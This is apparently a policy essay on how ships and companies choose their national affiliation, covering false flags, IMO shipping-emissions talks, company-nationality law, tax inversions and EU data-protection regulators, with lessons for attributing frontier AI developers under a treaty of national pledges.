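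The tanker *Range Vale* shows that a false flag can bear little resemblance to a real one. Built in 2005, it claimed the flags of Comoros, Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone within about five months, and the shipping database Equasis listed all three as false. Zimbabwe has no coast, no registrar of ships and no maritime authority. The Maritime Executive's *Madagascar and Landlocked Zimbabwe Warn IMO of False Flags* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the tanker was waiting off Egypt to pass through the Suez Canal. Another tanker that claimed Zimbabwe's flag, the *Ruby Cross*, had lost its classification. That would be disastrous for an ordinary owner, because lenders, insurers and customers expect a ship to be classed, but buyers of sanctioned oil may not insist on it.

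Port inspections do not always stop ships that fly false flags. Sint Maarten has no international registry, as the IMO told its members in May 2025. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors in the Tokyo region boarded ships claiming Sint Maarten's flag 39 times and detained them only seven times. In October 2025, the Tokyo authorities agreed to find better ways of dealing with fraudulent flags, and the IMO's 2026 registration guidelines are meant to help registries detect false papers.

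When a false flag stops working, an owner can try another or find a government willing to grant a real one. Windward tracked about 60 tankers that moved to Russia's flag in the first half of 2026 after they were discovered or came under growing pressure. Russia has no good standing to protect in the Paris system, where inspectors examined ships under its flag only four times in 2025. In the Tokyo region, inspectors detained Russian-flagged ships 24 times in 471 inspections, one detention over the limit for the top group. A flag can do fairly well on safety inspections and still shelter ships from sanctions, which the inspectors are not there to enforce.

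### Changing flag during a voyage

Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage or port call, except in the case of "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". It also bars a ship that uses the flags of two or more states for convenience from relying on any of those nationalities against other states. Other states may treat such a ship as having no nationality, and a navy may then board it.

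The exception weakens the rule. The rule clearly forbids a captain to replace Panama's flag with Liberia's without telling either registry. But if a willing state registers the ship by email while it is at sea, the owner can argue that this is a change of registry. Another government can answer that the word "real" applies to the change of registry as well as the transfer of ownership, and that a registration made to escape arrest is not real. The article does not settle the point or specify who should decide it. A ban on changing an AI developer's pledging state during a training run would have the same weakness if the developer could satisfy it with a new filing.

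In January 2026 the tanker *Bella 1* tried to use a new flag in this way. As the US Coast Guard chased it across the North Atlantic, it took the name *Marinera* and claimed Russia's flag, according to The Maritime Executive. American forces seized it anyway. The US government said the tanker had been flying a false flag and was therefore stateless. Russia protested that it had properly registered the ship and that no other state could use force against it.

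Both governments had an arguable case. If the tanker had no nationality when the chase began, the Americans already had the right to board it, and they could argue that a registration during the chase came too late to remove that right. Russia could reply that a stateless ship has no flag to change, so Article 92 did not prevent the tanker from acquiring one. The High Seas Convention of 1958, which still binds the United States, contains the same rule and exception.

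## How do national climate pledges treat ships under flags of convenience?

National climate pledges leave out ships on international voyages, whatever flag they fly. In the 1990s governments considered several ways of assigning these ships' emissions to states, but adopted none. They referred the problem to the International Maritime Organization, which in December 2026 postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions for the second time. Shipping is the closest precedent for an AI treaty of national pledges, because shipping companies can also choose their state.

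### Emissions on the high seas

Governments normally count emissions in the country where they occur. But on a long voyage a ship burns most of its fuel on the high seas, where it is under the flag state's jurisdiction but is not part of that state's territory. Emissions from a ferry between two Greek islands are easier to assign to a country. UNCTAD explains that states are responsible for domestic shipping under the climate convention and the Paris Agreement, but not for international shipping.

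The gap is large. International shipping produced almost 3% of the world's man-made greenhouse gases in 2018, nearly 10% more than it did in 2012.

### The eight options of 1996

The climate convention's technical body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, asked the secretariat for ways to allocate these emissions. The resulting paper, UNFCCC (1996), listed eight options.

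| Option | How someone could shift the result |
|---|---|
| 1. Allocate the emissions to nobody | There is nothing to shift |
| 2. Share them out in proportion to each state's own emissions | A shipowner could not shift it |
| 3. Country where the ship bought its fuel | Refuel in another port |
| 4. Country of the shipping company, of registration or of the operator | Form a company elsewhere, change flag or hire another operator |
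| 5. Country of the ship's departure or destination | Add a stop in a nearby country |
| 6. Country of the cargo's or passengers' departure or destination | Unload the cargo in a third country and ship it onward as a new consignment |
| 7. Country of the cargo's owner or the passengers' origin | Sell the cargo to a foreign trading company |
| 8. Country in whose waters the ship burned the fuel | Sail farther from the coast |

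The secretariat noted that ships could refuel elsewhere to avoid a tax, and that cargo might change owners during a voyage. The other moves in the table follow from how ships trade. The secretariat's own objections were mostly about missing data and incomplete coverage, and for those reasons it thought the last four options less practical. It rejected using national waters outright because so much of the fuel is burned outside them.

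A rule based on registration had one practical advantage, because ships already had to log their fuel deliveries and report them to the flag state. But the secretariat observed that many flag states had little direct responsibility for how their ships operated. Some were also outside the convention. Liberia, with 13.5% of the world's cargo tonnage, had not joined, and neither had Cyprus or Singapore. Among the 19 largest registers, those outside the convention had 26.8% of world tonnage, summed from the secretariat's figures. A rule based on the flag would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the fleet even if no owner had changed flags. The owner's country was a safer basis, since among the 19 largest shipowning countries, those outside the convention owned only about 8% of world tonnage.

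Fuel sales were easy to count, but the totals depended little on who ran the ships. The Netherlands, which has a huge fuel trade in Rotterdam, reported about 36 million tons of carbon dioxide from marine fuel in 1990. Norway reported 1.5 million, although Norwegians owned almost 8% of the world's cargo fleet. Fuel can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs, so owners already choose their refuelling ports by price. A Dutch fuel tax would probably have sent many of them to ports in other countries.

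Dividing shipping emissions among states in proportion to their national totals would have been the hardest rule to exploit, because nothing a shipowner did could change a state's share. Each party would have added about 2% to its own emissions. But a landlocked country would have been responsible for ships it could not control, and no state would have had a reason to deal with any one ship in particular.

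The EU has since adopted a version of the departure-and-destination rule. Its carbon market covers half of the emissions from a voyage between an EU port and a port outside the EU. To prevent owners from shortening the voyage that counts by adding a stop near the EU, the rules disregard container ships' stops at certain nearby transfer ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco. Owners can therefore also try to evade a rule based on voyages, but they have to send the ship to another port, which takes time and fuel.

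### One voyage, four responsible states

Suppose the Greek family's bulk carrier, now under Liberia's flag and operated by the firm in Cyprus, carries iron ore from Brazil to China. On the way to Brazil, it took on enough fuel in Singapore for the return. The loaded voyage burns 1,500 tons of fuel, and each ton produces about 3.15 tons of carbon dioxide, so the voyage emits about 4,725 tons.

- Under a rule based on registration, Liberia is responsible for the 4,725 tons.
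- Under a rule based on the operator, it is Cyprus.
- Under a rule based on fuel sales, it is Singapore.
- Under a rule based on the port of departure, it is Brazil.

The family could switch the ship's flag from Liberia to Panama by email. It could replace Cyprus by hiring a manager in Hong Kong, and Singapore by refuelling in South Africa. Brazil is harder to replace because the ore is there. If the rule assigned emissions to the country of departure, a stop in Malaysia would make Malaysia responsible for the last leg, but Brazil would still be responsible for most of the journey. If the rule used the destination instead, the same stop would be much more useful to an owner who wanted to avoid China, because China would be responsible only for the last leg.

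### The referral to the IMO

Governments in effect chose not to assign emissions from international shipping to any country. Countries report emissions from the fuel they sell for international voyages separately and leave them out of their national totals. The UNFCCC had warned that this would not settle who was ultimately responsible, because the IMO is not a party to the climate convention.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the referral formal. Article 2.2, quoted in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, tells industrialised countries to pursue limits on shipping emissions "working through" the IMO. How to allocate those emissions among countries stayed open for a while. An EU submission reproduced in the Danish report called for a prompt assessment so that governments would have a reasonable choice of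 options by 2005. CE Delft's *National allocation of international aviation and marine* (2000) estimated how many tons each country would receive under each of eight allocation options, but took no position on whether any was feasible.

The Paris Agreement does not mention international shipping and leaves the sector's emissions to the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Liberia can therefore meet its climate pledge without cutting the emissions of the thousands of ships on its register. A shipowner has no reason to change flag because of a pledge, since no state's pledge covers the ship.

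### A charge on the ship

The IMO has adopted efficiency rules for ships, but its main plan is the Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard combined with a charge on emissions. It would apply to nearly all ships of at least 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The IMO aims for shipping to reach net zero by about 2050.

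The version approved in April 2025 would rate each ship by its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used in a year, including emissions from making the fuel. UNCTAD gives the 2008 average as 93.3 grams per megajoule. To comply in full in 2028, a ship would have to be 17% below that average, at about 77.4 grams. A looser base target is 4% below the average, or about 89.6 grams. Each ton of emissions between the two targets would cost $100, and each ton above the base target would cost $380 unless it was covered by credits from cleaner ships or from the ship's own earlier years.

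Suppose the Greek family's ship uses 200 million megajoules in 2028, roughly 5,000 tons of fuel oil, and its fuel is as dirty as the 2008 average. Its emissions would include about 2,426 tons between the targets and 746 tons above the base target. The bill would be about $243,000 for the first amount and $284,000 for the second, or $526,000 in all after rounding. The money would go to an IMO fund that would reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

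The family would owe the same amount under Liberia's flag, Panama's or Greece's. Reflagging could free the ship from the rules only if the new flag state were outside the pollution treaty that contains them, and even then port inspectors could hold the ship to them. The flag would still matter, because the flag state would check the ship's figures and issue its certificate of compliance, so a lax registry could help an owner cheat.

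### How the largest flag states voted

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with about 25 abstentions, according to Riviera's *The great compromise*. China, India and the EU countries voted in favour, and Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. Sea and Job lists the Marshall Islands among the Pacific states that abstained. These states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and thought the deal too weak.

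In October governments met again to adopt the rules. The United States had threatened supporters with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions. According to Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, opposition was close to the one-third needed to defeat the framework when Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reported 21 abstentions, including those of Greece and Cyprus, which broke with the EU countries that voted against the delay.

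Herbert Engineering lists Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and Malta, but not the Marshall Islands, among the presumed supporters that voted for the delay or abstained. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Consensus-Building Process Underway at MPEC Meeting* says Liberia voted against the framework and Panama also opposed it, but governments did not vote on the framework itself that week.

A vote to adjourn also does not reliably show what a government wanted. Singapore, which had backed the framework in April, was the first to suggest adjourning, saying the IMO needed more time to consider the rules. Brazil told the meeting that delay amounted to rejection, because all the dates in the framework would need revising.

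### Liberia's alternative and the second delay

In 2026 Liberia, Argentina and Panama proposed keeping a fuel standard but removing the fund and the penalty payments. The targets would depend on which cleaner fuels ships could buy, and governments would review them every five years. Ship & Bunker's *IMO NZF Backing Fades as Support Builds for Liberia GFI Proposal* reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia supported the proposal at the committee's spring session, and that the United States called it "interesting".

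Liberian officials argued that shipowners would pass the carbon price on to poor countries that import food and sell raw materials over long distances, as allAfrica's *Liberia Pushes to Strip Carbon Price From Global Shipping Climate Deal* reported. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it was thin. Liberia's own impact assessment covered only one export, iron ore.

The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its ordinary session ran into the day reserved for adopting the framework, so it never held the adoption vote. Governments instead approved a compromise outline as the basis for more talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the two sets of targets with a single set that would split later, at a date still to be decided. Companies that missed their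 targets could invest in clean-shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. The rules could now begin in 2029 at the earliest, and the next talks are due in April 2027.

### Were flags of convenience to blame?

Open registries have unusual power over these rules. Once the IMO adopts an amendment of this kind, it takes effect unless objections come from a third of the treaty's parties or from parties with at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register close to half of that tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block a rule that a hundred governments wanted.

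States with large registries, such as Liberia, have not had to use their power to object to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, because it has never been adopted. When states voted in October 2025 to delay adoption, each had one vote, so the size of Liberia's fleet did not affect the result. A threat to object later may have influenced the negotiations, but there is better evidence that American pressure did. A statement from University College London, in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, cites the changes of position since April as evidence that the American threats worked. China, which does not depend on foreign shipowners for its fleet, also went from supporting the framework to supporting the delay.

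Competition between registries is not an obvious motive either, because a charge on every ship gives owners no reason to switch from Liberia's registry to Panama's. But the charge does raise costs for the registries' customers. In April 2026, the three largest registries joined leading tanker owners in asking governments to consider alternatives, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shipping Interests Call for Unity as IMO Net Zero Debate Approaches* (2026). The main shipowners' associations, whose members also use those flags, said they remained committed to the framework.

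The open-registry states did not act together either. In cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, an observer from a German conservation group put Panama and Liberia among the framework's opponents in December, alongside the United States, Saudi Arabia and Argentina. But Malta had backed the framework in the spring. The Marshall Islands seems to have had divided interests, since its registry was one of the three that wanted alternatives, while its government had joined other low-lying Pacific states in calling for a stronger charge.

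The long delay was due more to the decision not to allocate the emissions to any state. That decision removed any incentive for shipowners to choose a flag for its lenient pledge, but it also left no state responsible for the emissions while the IMO negotiated. Drafters of an AI treaty might likewise be tempted to refer developers that are hard to assign to a state to a new international body. If they did, they would need a temporary attribution rule for the years before that body reached an agreement.

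## How does the law decide which state a company belongs to?

A frontier developer is a company, so the rules on the nationality of ships do not apply to it. Governments and courts mainly use three tests for companies (place of incorporation, seat of management and ultimate control), and one company can belong to different states under different laws. Most of these laws let a company choose its state fairly freely. A few make the choice pointless. The clearest example is an American tax rule that treats some companies as American even after they have moved abroad.

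### Three tests, and what it takes to change each

Place of incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because an official only has to read a certificate. It is also the easiest to satisfy. Founders can incorporate a new company in almost any state, and an existing group can form a subsidiary there and transfer assets to it. Moving the parent company is harder, because directors and shareholders usually have to approve it and the old home state may tax the company as if it had sold its assets.

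Danish law once required a new private company to have at least 200,000 kroner in capital. A Danish couple instead formed a company, Centros, in Britain, which had no such minimum, and then asked to register a Danish branch. Centros had never traded in Britain, and Denmark refused. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register the branch, even though the couple had chosen British law to get around the Danish rule.

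Britain's highest court applied the seat-of-management test in 1906, when it held that De Beers, the diamond company, owed British tax although it was registered in South Africa and had its head office and mines there. Most of the directors lived in London and made the important decisions there. If officials consider only the board, a company can change its seat by holding board meetings in another country. It would also have to move some of its senior executives if officials consider where they work.

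Germany used to apply the seat test so strictly that a foreign company could lose its legal standing. After two Germans bought all the shares in Überseering, a Dutch company, German courts decided that its seat had moved to Germany. Because it had not been formed under German law, the courts would not let it sue a builder over faulty work. This left the company without a nationality in German law, as a ship is left without one when its flag is not recognised. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Germany had to recognise Überseering as a Dutch company.

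Ultimate control is the hardest of the three to change, because the owners have to sell or give up their power over the company. Governments have often used this test in wartime. In 1916 Britain's highest court treated an English tyre company as an enemy because Germans held all but one of its 25,000 shares. The test works less well for a company with thousands of small shareholders, which may have no controller. Governments can also look at where a company came from, as Chinese officials did when they reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

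When two states use different tests, a company can end up belonging to neither. Apple incorporated a subsidiary, Apple Operations International, in Ireland but managed it from California. The United States used the place of incorporation and regarded the subsidiary as Irish, while Ireland used the place of management and regarded it as foreign. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that the subsidiary had received about $30 billion in four years without being resident for tax in any country. Ireland later changed its law. If the parties to an AI treaty each chose their own attribution rule, a developer could similarly try to arrange its business so that no state's pledge covered it.

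### A Canadian company with Belgian owners

The leading international case on company nationality is *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The International Court of Justice had to decide whether Belgium could bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company with an electricity business in Spain.

Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. Its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Belgium claimed that Belgians had owned most of the shares since some years after the First World War, but Spain disputed this. The company stopped paying interest on its bonds during the civil war, and the Spanish authorities later refused it the foreign currency it needed to pay its sterling bondholders.

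In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently acquired some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt. The court did so three days later and ordered the seizure of the group's assets. The bankruptcy trustees then created new shares in the subsidiaries, cancelled the old ones held outside Spain, and moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In 1952 a newly formed Spanish company bought the new shares at auction and took over the whole business.

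Canada complained to Spain several times from 1948 onwards but eventually stopped. Belgium went to the International Court of Justice, which rejected its claim by fifteen votes to one. The judges distinguished the company's rights from the shareholders' interests. Spain had directed its actions at the company, so only the company's national state could claim, even if the shares had become worthless. Canada's decision to stop did not entitle Belgium to step in, because each state decides for itself whether to protect a company.

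The Court applied what it called the traditional rule, that a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some governments protected a company only if its management or many of its owners were also in the country, but found that no "genuine connection" test for companies had won general acceptance. Both sides had relied on the Nottebohm judgment, which had required such a connection for a person, but the Court said there could be "no analogy" with that case.

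Even so, the judges also listed Barcelona Traction's ties to Canada. It had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers there for more than 50 years, and its board had met there for many years. They called this "a close and permanent connection". Belgium had also accepted that the company was Canadian, so the Court never had to consider a company whose only tie to its home state was an address. The judgment is therefore weaker support for paper companies than its rejection of Nottebohm might suggest.

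The Court also discussed "lifting the corporate veil", which means looking past a company to the people behind it. National courts do this in cases of fraud, for example, or to prevent "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". The judges accepted that international law could also allow this in special circumstances, although they found none that helped Belgium. The judgment made incorporation the normal test, but it would also give some support to drafters who wanted an AI treaty to look past a developer's subsidiary.

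### Article 9 and its conditions

The International Law Commission, the UN body that had once drafted the genuine-link rule for ships, returned to companies in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. Article 9 keeps the state of incorporation as the normal answer. Another state replaces it only if all of these conditions are met:

1. Nationals of another state or states control the company.
2. The company has no substantial business activities in the state where it is incorporated.
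3. Its seat of management is in another state.
4. Its financial control is in that same state.

The American developer in the earlier example transfers its models to a subsidiary in a small state. If the subsidiary has no staff or customers there, and executives in California make its decisions and control its money, it meets all four conditions and Article 9 would treat it as American. But the developer could avoid the exception by making sure the subsidiary fails any one condition. It could open a real office in the small state, which might count as substantial business because the article sets no minimum. Or it could move financial control to London and leave the managers in California. No single state would then satisfy both conditions 3 and 4, and the subsidiary would keep the nationality of the small state.

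The Commission struggled to agree even on the normal rule. While drafting, it leaned towards requiring a registered office in the state of incorporation, as the judges had in 1970. One objection, according to a United Nations record of the debate, was that companies often have their registered office outside the state where they were formed. The final article requires only incorporation. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, also opposed the exception, because it extended the 1970 rule to a state where the company was not incorporated.

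Article 9 has probably had little influence on where companies incorporate, because few founders would think much about diplomatic protection when making that choice.

### Investment treaties and shell companies

Investment treaties matter more to companies, because they often let an investor from one state bring its own claim against the other state before arbitrators. Many of these treaties treat a company as belonging to the state where it is incorporated. An investor whose home state has no treaty with the country it invests in can therefore form a company in a state that does, and own its business there through that company. Mobil, the oil company, put a Dutch holding company above its investments in Venezuela for this reason.

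Some treaties limit the practice with a denial-of-benefits clause. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, lets a state refuse the treaty's investment protections to a company if people from a third state own or control it and it has no substantial business where it is incorporated. This test is simpler than the one in Article 9 because the managers' location doesn't matter.

The mining company Pac Rim Cayman, which had a Canadian parent, moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in 2007. It then brought a claim against El Salvador under a trade agreement that the United States and several Central American countries had joined but Canada had not. In 2012 the arbitrators let El Salvador deny the company the agreement's benefits, because it only held assets and its activities had hardly changed when it became American. The company could still pursue a claim under El Salvador's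 own investment law, but it lost that claim in 2016.

A denial clause may not take effect automatically. In a 2005 decision on a Cypriot company's claim against Bulgaria, arbitrators held that a state must exercise its right to deny benefits, and that the denial applies only from then on. A government that waits until a shell company sues may therefore be too late, though other tribunals have been more lenient.

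### Philip Morris moves to Hong Kong

On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris, the tobacco group, owned its Australian business through a Swiss company. In September it decided to transfer the business to Philip Morris Asia, a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and it completed the transfer in February 2011. Parliament enacted the law on 21 November. Philip Morris Asia started its case under the treaty the same day, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*.

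Australia argued that the company had changed its structure to create a claim. The company replied that Australia would have to prove bad faith, and that nobody could have been sure in 2010 that the law would pass. The prime minister had changed in June, and the August election had produced a minority government. The company also offered business reasons for the move, including tax.

The arbitrators dismissed the case, which was administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague, in December 2015. In their *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility*, they agreed that companies may restructure to gain a treaty's protection against future disputes in general. But they held that doing so is an abuse once a specific dispute is foreseeable, meaning there is "a reasonable prospect" of the measure that would cause it. Australia did not have to prove bad faith.

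The arbitrators found that the dispute had been foreseeable since the announcement in April 2010. It made no difference that the law took 19 months to pass, because democracies often legislate slowly, or that the government was in a minority, because it had never withdrawn the plan. The company did not call as witnesses the people who had decided on the restructuring, and its internal papers contained no detailed explanation of the business case. The arbitrators concluded that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the restructuring was to bring the claim.

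The earlier tribunal in the *Pac Rim* case had suggested a stricter standard, under which a government had to show that the dispute was very likely when the company moved. The Philip Morris standard is easier for a government to meet, but it still gives companies a good reason to move early. If Philip Morris had transferred its Australian business in 2005, the arbitrators would probably have had to hear the case.

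A similar timing rule could help an AI treaty. A developer that moved after its government announced a strict pledge could still be held to that pledge, while one that had moved years earlier could not. But the penalty would have to be different, because Philip Morris wanted the treaty's protection and the arbitrators could defeat its plan by denying it. A developer trying to escape a pledge wants to avoid an obligation, so it would lose little if the treaty denied it benefits.

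### The American rule on companies that move abroad for tax

For tax purposes, the United States generally treats a company as domestic if it was formed under American law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several companies, including Ingersoll-Rand and Tyco, used this test to become foreign through a corporate inversion. They placed a new parent company in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands above the American one, and shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the new parent. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a study for Congress, found that these moves involved little or no shift in real economic activity. The companies typically kept their headquarters in the United States.

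Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. The section applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property and the American company's former shareholders end up with a large part of the new parent. The important figure is their ownership share:

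ownership share = shares they receive for their old stock ÷ all shares in the new parent

Suppose an American developer worth $100 billion merges with a foreign company under a new Irish parent, which pays both companies' shareholders in its own shares. The larger the foreign company, the smaller the percentage of the parent that the developer's old shareholders will own.

| Old shareholders' share | Value of the foreign company | Result under section 7874 |
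|---|---|---|
| 82% | About $22 billion | The United States taxes the Irish parent as an American company |
| 70% | About $43 billion | The parent counts as foreign, but the American company faces extra tax rules for ten years |
| 55% | About $82 billion | The section does not apply |

The old shareholders hold 82% of the new parent, which is above the 80% limit. They may still complete the merger, and the new parent is Irish for other purposes, but the American tax authorities treat it as an American company, so the tax advantage of moving disappears.

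At 70%, they are between the 60% and 80% limits, so the American company must now pay tax on any gain from transferring property to the foreign side of the group, and on income from licensing property to it. If it transferred its models to the Irish parent at a gain of $10 billion, it would owe at least $2.1 billion at the current rate of 21%. Losses from other years could not reduce the bill. This might matter especially to an AI developer, since software and models are easy to transfer and a young company may have large losses.

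If the old shareholders hold 55% of the combined company, the section doesn't apply to the new parent, but they have given up almost half of the company. To get that result, they need a foreign partner worth more than two-thirds as much as their own company, so a letterbox company in Bermuda isn't enough.

The section has one other exception, for groups with substantial business activities in the new parent's country. The law left the Treasury to define "substantial", and at one time the Treasury set the threshold at 10% of the group's activity. It raised the threshold to 25% in 2012, after the insurance firm Aon and the drilling companies Ensco and Rowan had used this exception to move to Britain.

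### What happened to inversions

The 2004 law largely ended moves to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Some companies then turned to mergers with smaller firms in countries such as Ireland, Britain and Canada. Under the merger that the manufacturer Eaton announced with Cooper in 2012, Eaton's shareholders were to own 73% of the new Irish parent, below the 80% limit. The expected tax benefit was $165 million in 2016. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* found a smaller average benefit among the companies it studied, a net fall of about $45 million in worldwide tax expense.

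Companies could also change the ownership share by filling the foreign partner with cash to make it look larger, or by paying a special dividend before the merger to shrink the American company. In 2014 the Treasury began to disregard these steps. The drug company AbbVie and the banana company Chiquita dropped their plans, but Burger King completed its merger with the Canadian chain Tim Hortons.

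The largest deal, Pfizer's planned merger with the Irish company Allergan, failed in 2016. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the merged company, but Allergan had grown by buying American companies. On 4 April the Treasury issued a rule that excluded from the ownership calculation the part of a foreign company's value that came from such purchases in the previous three years. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, estimated that this would raise the Pfizer shareholders' share to about 70% and bring the merger under section 7874. Pfizer withdrew on 6 April.

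According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, newly inverted companies made up 20% of foreign direct investment in American businesses in 2015, but no significant share in 2016 or 2017. Marples and Gravelle report that acquisitions from Ireland fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Not all of these acquisitions were inversions, and a single large deal can distort one year's total. Congress also made moving less attractive by cutting the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017. But the decline had started well before then, so the Treasury rules probably caused much of it.

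A few companies still moved. Cardtronics, which operated cash machines, announced a move to Britain in 2016 under the business-activity exception, presumably because it did enough of its business there. Others merged with foreign firms of about their own size. These cases suggest the rule worked roughly as Congress intended, since companies could still leave if their business or ownership really changed.

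### Choosing a data-protection regulator in Europe

In the EU, a company can benefit from its choice of country even when the law is the same everywhere. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies in every member state, but national authorities enforce it. To spare companies that operate across borders from dealing with all of them, the law gives each company a lead regulator, which is the authority in the country of its "main establishment".

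The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead. A company with no office in the EU has no lead regulator, so every national authority can act against it.

In 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million over the way it obtained consent for personalised advertising, even though Google had long had its European headquarters in Dublin. The authority held that the headquarters did not put Ireland's regulator in the lead, because Google's Irish company did not make the relevant decisions at the time. France's highest administrative court later agreed. By then, Google had made its Irish company responsible for most European users' data.

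OpenAI made a similar change. When Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so regulators in other countries could open their own cases. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin later that year. From 15 February 2024, OpenAI Ireland Limited became the company responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which allowed Ireland's Data Protection Commission to become the lead regulator.

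Even after the move, the Italian authority could still fine OpenAI for earlier conduct. It did so in December 2024, for €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. It also sent the file to Dublin so that the Irish authority could look into any breaches that had continued after the move.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI had to change to qualify. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, advised that an EU headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data. If people outside the EU make them, the company has no lead regulator. OpenAI develops its models mainly in California, so another authority might ask which decisions its Dublin office makes. But OpenAI did not have to move its research staff or data centres to change its regulator.

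It is also unclear whether OpenAI chose Ireland for lenient enforcement. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there because of low tax, an English-speaking workforce and the presence of other technology companies. A company can choose its lead regulator, but other regulators can object to that regulator's draft decisions and take a dispute to the Board, which can overrule it. The Irish authority's draft decision on Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States proposed no fine, but in 2023 the Board required one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

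### The AI Act's single supervisor

The EU's AI Act leaves much less room for such a choice. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can supervise and enforce the duties specific to these models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

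A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in one of the member states. It can choose Ireland, but it gets no advantage from the choice because the Commission will still supervise the model. Location matters more for other parts of the Act, because national authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems built with these models.

The Commission can do this because it already has legal powers over the whole EU market. A worldwide treaty with national pledges would have no such body unless its parties created one. The Act also depends on sales, so a developer that trained a powerful model but kept it off the European market could mostly avoid the Commission, wherever it was based.

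### Which tests changed behaviour?

The evidence is strongest for Section 7874. Companies gave up mergers they had already announced, and Pfizer did so within two days of a rule change. It helped that the American tax authorities could tax the American business and leave the Irish registration alone, so they did not need anyone to agree that a company was not really Irish. The law of the sea gave no such limited remedy to states that doubted the link between a ship and its flag.

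The limits in section 7874 were also clear enough for a company's lawyers to calculate the result before a merger. The drawback is that lawyers can design a deal to fall just below a limit. The Treasury had to keep closing gaps for more than ten years, and could do so quickly because Congress had given it the power to write detailed rules. It would be much harder to close gaps quickly in an AI treaty that dozens of governments had to amend.

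The European rule on main establishments had the opposite effect on behaviour, because it rewarded companies for setting up an office and giving it some authority. This may have helped enforcement, since a regulator in Dublin can question the office's staff and inspect its records. The effect of the Philip Morris decision is less clear. It probably discourages late restructuring, but a well-advised company can restructure sooner.

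Even section 7874 applies only to American companies that leave, so it does not affect a company whose founders incorporate it abroad from the start. An AI developer that already has valuable American assets would have trouble escaping such a rule, but the founders of a new one could avoid it by incorporating abroad before the company has anything to tax.

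## Is a frontier AI developer as free to move as a ship?

On paper, a developer can move almost as easily as a ship. It can form a company in another state and give that company a model or a treaty duty without moving its engineers. Moving the business itself would be far harder, at least out of the United States. In June 2026, a single letter from the American government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

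### Four ways to move

The easiest move is to reincorporate within the same country. An American developer formed in Delaware could become a Nevada company if its board and shareholders agreed. This would change the law governing its internal affairs, such as its directors' duties to shareholders. Nussbaum expected American states to compete over AI as they already do over finance, where Delaware attracts companies, South Dakota attracts trusts and Wyoming attracts people who want to pay less tax. Such competition could weaken a state AI law that depended on where a company was incorporated. But moving between states would not affect a national pledge, because the United States would still pledge for the developer. Even a move from France to Ireland might make no difference if the EU made one pledge for all its members, as it does under the Paris Agreement.

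Setting up a foreign subsidiary costs a little more. The developer can transfer its models to the subsidiary, or keep them and make the subsidiary responsible for reporting under the treaty and answering for any breach. Under a rule based on incorporation, either step changes which state pledges for the developer. The home state keeps its authority over the parent company, the staff and the data centres, so it can still order the parent to change how it trains or sells a model.

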